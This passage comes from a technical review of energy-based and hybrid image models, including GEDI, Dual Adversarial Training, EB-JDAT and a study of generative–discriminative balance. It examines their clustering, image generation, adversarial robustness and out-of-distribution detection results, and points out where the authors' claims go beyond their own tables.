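| GEDI without the generative loss | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| GEDI | 0.94 | 1.00 |

As the theorem predicts, removing the prior loss puts every point in one cluster, and removing the invariance loss produces clusters that barely correspond to the two shapes. Removing the generative loss lowers the score on circles by 0.17 but raises it slightly on moons.

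On the circles data, SwAV cut both rings in half with a straight line. This produces two equal clusters and separates only the few points near the line from their noisy copies. A boundary in the gap between the rings would separate almost no points from their copies, so the invariance loss is only slightly lower for this correct boundary. That may be why the generative term helps here. An energy model assigns low density to the gap, and sharing weights with it may make a boundary there easier to learn.

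For images, Sansone and Manhaeve used an eight-layer residual network with about one million parameters for SVHN and CIFAR-10, and four million for CIFAR-100. Each update ran 20 Langevin steps from a buffer of 10,000 samples. The energy-only model in their tables carries the name JEM, but it uses no labels and trains only the generative term. The table gives means over five random seeds:

| Method | NMI, SVHN | NMI, CIFAR-10 | NMI, CIFAR-100 | FID, CIFAR-10 |
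|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative loss only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 223 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 382 |
| SwAV | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 410 |
| GEDI without the generative loss | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 403 |
| GEDI | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 214 |

Sansone and Manhaeve claim that GEDI outperforms all its competitors by a large margin. For clustering, this is true only against some of them, and GEDI without the generative loss does at least as well on all three datasets. The difference of 0.02 on SVHN is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.04, so the results show no clear effect of the generative term. Sansone's earlier workshop paper reported 0.21 on SVHN without the generative term and 0.25 with it, but that advantage disappeared when Sansone and Manhaeve used five seeds.

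The generative term did not improve the features either. A linear classifier trained on them reached 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 31% on CIFAR-100 with or without the term. On SVHN, accuracy was 54% with it and 59% without it. The term did improve EBCLR's features, so its effect seems to depend on the method it is combined with.

The NMI of 0.87 on CIFAR-100 is hard to reconcile with these accuracies. With 100 equal-sized clusters and an NMI that high, labeling each cluster with its most common class would be at least about 55% accurate. The linear classifier, which was trained on the true labels, reached only 31%. It may have used features from an earlier layer or trained for too short a time. The NMI may instead be an average over small batches, which would inflate it. In a batch of 64 images, even random assignment to 100 clusters scores about 0.9. It is unclear which explanation is right.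 The comparison between the two versions of GEDI would hold under any of them, but the absolute score deserves little weight until someone reproduces it.

GEDI learned to generate images as well as cluster them. Its FID of 214 on CIFAR-10 is about half that of SwAV, but it is still very poor, far above the roughly 38 of IGEBM and the original JEM, even allowing for differences in how FID is computed. The energy-only model scored slightly worse than GEDI, which suggests that the small network or its training settings caused the poor result.

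### Detection in both directions

The paper's main text reports detection results only for models trained on SVHN, and its appendix covers the other two training sets. The table below combines the results from both. All figures are AUROC for the gradient-norm score, so they do not measure how well the energy itself ranks images.

| Trained on | Tested on | Generative loss only | Barlow Twins | SwAV | GEDI without the generative loss | GEDI |
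|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

An AUROC of 0.10 means that in nine out of ten random pairs, the score ranks the CIFAR-10 photograph as more typical than the house number, although the network was trained on house numbers. That is much worse than guessing, but the score still separates the two datasets well, since reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.90, which is higher than GEDI's 0.80.

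The same reversal would raise the result on SVHN from 0.11 to 0.89 for the network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.57 for GEDI. In both cases, log p(x) is steeper around the network's own training images than around the unfamiliar ones. One plausible reason is that a network trained only to cluster responds most strongly to small changes in the patterns it has learned, such as the edges of digits, and barely responds to images without them. The invariance and prior losses do not push log p(x) to be flat around the training data, so the gradient norm need not mean what it does in an energy model.

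Reversing the score would not make it a reliable detector. The reversed score would get between 0.45 and 0.54 on the other three pairs that do not involve training on SVHN, and the direction of a score must be chosen before seeing the test results. But the gap between 0.80 and 0.10 mostly reflects the use of an energy model's score on networks that were not trained as energy models, so it does not measure how much the generative term improves detection. A fairer test would give the clustering networks a score that suits them, as Tack and colleagues did for SimCLR. This could, for example, be the distance to the nearest training features or the confidence in the chosen cluster.

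The energy-only model is a better baseline because the gradient norm means the same thing for it as for GEDI. GEDI scores higher on five of the six pairs and 0.01 lower on the other, and the average rises from 0.56 to 0.63. So clustering seems to help an energy model modestly, much as labels helped JEM more than IGEBM with the same score. The gains on CIFAR-100 for the model trained on CIFAR-10 (0.53 to 0.61) and on SVHN (0.44 to 0.57) are the most interesting, because density models usually fail in these cases.

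Even these gains are uncertain, because the detection tables don't report variation between runs. Their values are the same as in Sansone's 2023 workshop paper, so the detection experiments were evidently not among those repeated with five seeds. Knopov's repeat runs of JEM showed that detection can vary a lot even within a single run.

Training on SVHN also makes the main result look stronger than it is. Even Glow succeeds in that setting, and GEDI's energy-only baseline scores 0.73 there but 0.44 when the two datasets are swapped. The two-stage version falls further, from 0.94 to 0.31. A much simpler model therefore already achieves most of the combination's apparent success on SVHN.

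Sansone and Manhaeve call the SVHN results in the appendix "almost optimal" but "not generally valid". They interpret the results for the other training sets as a sign that the models treat all the datasets as in-distribution, citing Nalisnick and colleagues' work on density models. This interpretation fits the values near 0.5 but not the 0.11, where the network clearly distinguishes the two datasets but gets their order wrong. Sansone and Manhaeve nevertheless claim in the abstract that GEDI outperforms existing self-supervised methods in detection by a wide margin. Among the models trained on CIFAR-10, SwAV does better than GEDI on SVHN, with 0.62.

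### Small networks and a known number of clusters

One million parameters is very few for image classification. Results from small networks may exaggerate the conflict between the objectives or the benefit of combining them. Elflein and colleagues apparently saw an exaggerated benefit with their small network on FashionMNIST.

Scaling up GEDI requires more compute for its sampler, which adds 20 Langevin steps to every update. The method drops SwAV's Sinkhorn-Knopp step, but that step takes little compute. Sansone and Manhaeve name ImageNet as the next target, where sampling had already been an obstacle for EBCLR.

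GEDI also requires the number of clusters and their relative sizes to be set in advance. Sansone and Manhaeve acknowledge that this could limit its use where new classes can appear or some classes are much rarer than others. The prior loss in their image experiments assumes clusters of equal size, which is right for CIFAR-10 but not for SVHN, where ones are about three times as common as nines. The loss would therefore penalize a network that sorted the SVHN digits perfectly, and the network could lower its loss by moving some ones into the cluster for nines.

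## Adversarial training as a replacement for Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling is slow and often unstable, and it was an obstacle to training EBCLR and GEDI on ImageNet. Adversarial training is another way to produce negative samples. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a joint energy model on ImageNet. The model classified 75.8% of test images correctly and generated realistic images. None of their runs diverged, but the generative term did not improve out-of-distribution detection.

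### Attacks and Langevin steps

An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. The usual way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how changing each pixel would affect the classification loss, then moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds a fixed limit, PGD pulls the image back to that limit. It then repeats these steps. Adversarial training runs this search on every training image and trains the classifier to give the altered images their original labels.

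For CIFAR images, a common limit on the ℓ2 norm of the change (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) is 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, shifts each one by about 2 of the 255 brightness levels.

The loss that PGD raises is a difference between two of JEM's energies:

−log p(y|x) = E(x, y) − E(x)

An attack therefore raises E(x, y) and lowers E(x), and a Langevin step also lowers E(x). For example, if a picture of a frog has the logits 5, 2 and 1 for frog, cat and truck, and an attack changes them to 3, 6 and 1, the loss rises from 0.07 to 3.05. The energy of the picture with the label "frog" rises from −5 to −3, but the energy of the picture alone falls from −5.07 to −6.05. The network now labels the picture "cat" and rates it as more typical than before.

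In *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe PGD as a biased way to sample from the model. Unlike a Langevin chain that starts from noise, PGD starts from a training image, stays close to it, adds no noise and moves away from the correct label. They note that training on such samples is generally more stable than training JEM.

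### Why robust classifiers can generate images

An adversarially trained classifier can generate recognizable images by starting from noise and changing the pixels to raise the probability of a chosen class. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure produces meaningless patterns.

Wang and colleagues explain this with the gradient of JEM's joint likelihood, ∇f(x)[y] − ∇f(x′)[y′], where x′ is a sample from the model and y′ is a label drawn from the model's predictions for it. Adding and subtracting ∇f(x′)[y] gives

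(∇f(x)[y] − ∇f(x′)[y]) + (∇f(x′)[y] − ∇f(x′)[y′])

They call the first bracket the consistency gradient and the second the contrastive gradient. Averaged over y′, the contrastive gradient equals ∇ log p(y|x′). Adversarial training makes this same update if x′ is an adversarial example, so Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a biased form of maximum likelihood. If real images replace the samples, the whole expression becomes the gradient for ordinary classification. They argue that an ordinary classifier can't generate realistic images because it never trains on samples from its own model.

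Their explanation is incomplete, because adversarial training omits the consistency gradient. It is the only part that compares the logits of different images and can therefore set the level of the energy. The contrastive gradient does not constrain that level, and neither does ordinary classification training. Wang and colleagues connect the consistency gradient to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the class probabilities of an image and its altered copy. Those probabilities do not depend on the level of the logits, so TRADES does not constrain the energy level either. Adversarial training therefore gives the network useful gradients towards a class, but it does not directly train log p(x).

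The generated images are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, the best sampling method for a robust classifier reached an Inception score of 9.80, compared with 8.76 for JEM. The Inception score is high when another classifier labels the images confidently and they cover many classes. But the FID was 55.9, worse than JEM's 38.4. Wang and colleagues also used their theory to improve the sampling formula, which lowered the FID by less than one point.

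### A generative term with a binary loss

Yin and colleagues call their method Dual Adversarial Training (DAT). It adds a term that does train the level of the energy, based on earlier work by Yin, Li and Rohde, in *Learning Energy-Based Models with Adversarial Training*. One update works as follows:

1. Alter a labelled training image with PGD and compute the cross-entropy on the result.
2. Take an image from an auxiliary dataset and draw a random label y′.
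3. Move that image T steps down E(x, y′), with a fixed step length, no added noise and no limit on the total change.
4. Compute the generative loss, −log σ(−E(real)) − log(1 − σ(−E(sample))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

For the CIFAR datasets, the auxiliary images come from 80 Million Tiny Images. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used 300,000 photographs from Open Images whose labels do not overlap with ImageNet's classes. They draw a label first because training often diverged when they lowered E(x) directly.

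The generative loss trains the network to distinguish real images from samples, and it automatically weights each image's gradient. A real image with an energy of −5.07 gets a weight of 0.006, because the network already classifies it as real. A sample with an energy of −1.86 gets a weight of 0.87. A sample with an energy of about 37, the average in Knopov's collapsed JEM runs, would get about 10⁻¹⁶.

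Adversarial training of the classifier also helps stabilize the generative term, because it limits the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels. When Yin and colleagues used ordinary classification training instead, these gradients grew by orders of magnitude. Batch normalization also caused instability, so they first trained a robust classifier with batch normalization, then froze its statistics and added the generative term. On ImageNet, this second stage took about one pass through the data or less. They ran the method five times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

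The drawback of this stability is that even a perfect DAT model does not learn a density. Suppose one kind of photograph makes up 90% of the data and another 10%. If the common kind had lower energy, a perfect search would place every negative sample among those photographs, and training would push their energy back up. At the optimum, both kinds have an energy of exactly zero. Yin and colleagues prove this and acknowledge that the model cannot tell common images from rare ones.

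Yin and colleagues list effective out-of-distribution detection among the method's benefits, but their proof guarantees only that images that never occur in the data have an energy of at least zero. An unfamiliar image could therefore have the same energy as the training data even at the optimum.

### Accuracy, robustness and image quality

The table compares DAT with adversarial training alone. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The attacks can change each image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5 for CIFAR and 3 for ImageNet.

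| Training set and network | Method | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 92.4 | 75.7 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | DAT, T = 40 | 91.9 | 75.8 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 72.2 | 47.8 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | DAT, T = 45 | 65.8 | 45.9 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | 64.9 | 40.0 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DAT, T = 15 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 6.9 |
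| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial training | 78.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | DAT, T = 110 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 3.3 |

DAT is far more robust than JEM, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 40.5%. That robustness comes from adversarial training, and the generative term barely changes it. The table shows a larger change for ConvNeXt-L, but that model was originally trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel separately. It was then trained with DAT against ℓ2 attacks, the kind used in the table. Under ℓ∞ attacks, its robust accuracy fell from 59.4% to 51.9%.

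The generative term reduces accuracy in every case, from half a point on CIFAR-10 to 6.4 points on CIFAR-100. Running the search for longer worsens the trade-off between accuracy and sample quality. On CIFAR-100, raising T from 45 to 50 improved the FID from 10.7 to 9.5 but reduced accuracy from 65.8% to 60.1%. These results are hard to reconcile with Yin and colleagues' claim that hybrid models "need not compromise on any dimension".

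DAT's FID of 3.3 on ImageNet matches or beats several dedicated image generators, but the comparison favors DAT because it starts from a real photograph and turns it into an image of the chosen class, while a diffusion model starts from noise. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L got its best FID, 44.5, with zero steps, so that figure is the FID of unaltered Open Images photographs. In a fairer test on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained DAT from pure noise and got an FID of 12.0, still much better than JEM's.

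DAT does not reliably keep JEM's main benefit for classification, better calibration. Compared with adversarial training alone, it lowers expected calibration error from 3.4% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 but raises it from 4.2% to 18.4% on CIFAR-100.

### Detection with and without the generative term

Yin and colleagues tested detection on near and far OOD images, and on OOD images altered, within an ℓ2 limit of 1, to make the detector treat them as in-distribution. The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. RATIO, a 2020 method by Augustin and colleagues, uses the same auxiliary images as DAT but trains the classifier to be unsure about them, even under attack.

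| Score | Model | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, attacked | SVHN | SVHN, attacked | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | JEM | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Confidence | Adversarial training | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Confidence | DAT | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Energy | DAT | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Confidence | RATIO | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

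Adversarial training makes detection much harder to fool, but the generative term adds almost nothing on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it lowers the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.74 to 0.70. On ImageNet, where all the test sets are far OOD, it lowers the AUROC on SVHN from 0.92 to 0.88.

DAT's energy is excellent at detecting noise but worse than its confidence at detecting both sets of photographs. The paper does not report energy scores for an ordinary classifier or for one with adversarial training alone, so it does not isolate the generative term's effect on the energy. In experiments by Liu, Owens and colleagues, an ordinary classifier's energy reached 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.91 on SVHN. Those networks differ from DAT's, but the figures show no advantage for DAT.

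This is disappointing for a method that uses auxiliary outliers, since energy fine-tuning with images from the same collection reached 0.94 on CIFAR-100. A likely reason is that DAT raises an outlier's energy only after moving it many steps towards the training data. The loss never directly raises the energy of the unaltered outlier, the kind of input a detector usually receives. Yin and colleagues suggest combining their loss with RATIO's.

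### Bringing three kinds of energy together

To look for a link between energy and robustness, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured the average difference in energy between clean CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions. The difference was 10.18 for an ordinary classifier, 5.93 for JEM, 2.66 for SADA-JEM and 1.46 for adversarial training. As it shrank, robust accuracy rose from nearly zero to 7%, 44% and 55%. In their plots, the energies of real and generated images matched more closely for JEM-type models than for adversarial training.

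They concluded that a model should bring all three kinds of energy together. Their method, EB-JDAT, keeps JEM's Langevin sampling and classifies adversarial examples, but adds a third objective:

minimize over weights: average of [ maximum over x̃ near x of (E(x̃) − E(x)) ]

The inner search takes five steps to find a nearby image x̃ with high energy, and training then lowers that energy towards the clean image's. This reduced the average difference to 0.89. However, the printed gradient formulas contradict this objective because they use the same sign for adversarial examples as for Langevin samples. Training should lower the energy of adversarial examples and raise that of Langevin samples.

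Jiang and colleagues argue that adversarial examples lie in regions of low density. Their plots show E(x, y), the energy of an image with its correct label. This energy rises when an attack makes that label less likely. But E(x, y) can rise while E(x) falls, as in the frog example, so the plots do not show that attacks make images less typical under p(x), the density used for out-of-distribution detection.

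The best version of EB-JDAT reaches 66.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 55.5% for the best earlier method in the same table. The paper's introduction gives 68.76%, but the table lists that figure for a weaker attack. These attacks use the ℓ∞ limit, so the figures are not comparable with DAT's. EB-JDAT's clean accuracy is 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and 68.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.1% and 80.7% for ordinary training, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as close to the original.

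Their ablation on CIFAR-10 adds the energy terms one at a time to a slightly less robust version:

| Training objective | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify adversarial examples | 89.0 | 63.0 | 173.5 |
| Also align adversarial energies | 89.8 | 64.7 | 42.6 |
| Also train log p(x) with Langevin samples | 90.4 | 64.6 | 39.7 |

The model in the first row already beats the best earlier method by 7.5 points, so most of the gain in robustness comes from something other than the energy terms. But that model collapsed at epoch 41, whereas the versions with aligned energies did not. Aligning the energies also accounts for most of the improvement in image quality, while the Langevin term adds relatively little. The main experiments do not test out-of-distribution detection.

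### Varying the balance between the two terms

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, returned to JEM's Langevin sampling to study how much weight each term should get. They trained 11 networks with the same architecture and data but different values of α, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). For ImageNet, they trained on the compressed codes of a pre-trained autoencoder to keep the computation manageable.

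They also rescale the generative term so that its gradient is as large as the discriminative term's. At α = 0.5, the two terms therefore influence training equally, which differs from weighting them equally, as JEM's likelihood does. For example, if the generative gradient is 100 times larger before rescaling, the generative term gets a hundredth of the discriminative term's weight.

The study measured how closely the networks match human vision, using six tests:

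- judging how similar distorted image patches look
- judging how glossy a surface looks
- reproducing how people's answers vary on ambiguous CIFAR-10 images
- making the same mistakes as people on transformed images
- relying on shape when an object's shape and texture conflict
- using the same parts of an image as people to recognize an object

Intermediate values of α, often around 0.5, gave the best match on all six. Moving test images down the energy gradient also made the networks rely more on shape. In Knopov's experiments, moving images this way made out-of-distribution detection worse, so making a network more human-like does not necessarily improve detection.

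None of the six tests measures out-of-distribution detection. The study uses the term "out-of-distribution" for accuracy on transformed images of known classes, but a detector should often accept such images. The same 11 networks would suit a detection test because the network at α = 0 is an ordinary classifier. Comparing its energy score with the others' on near-OOD images would measure what the generative term adds.
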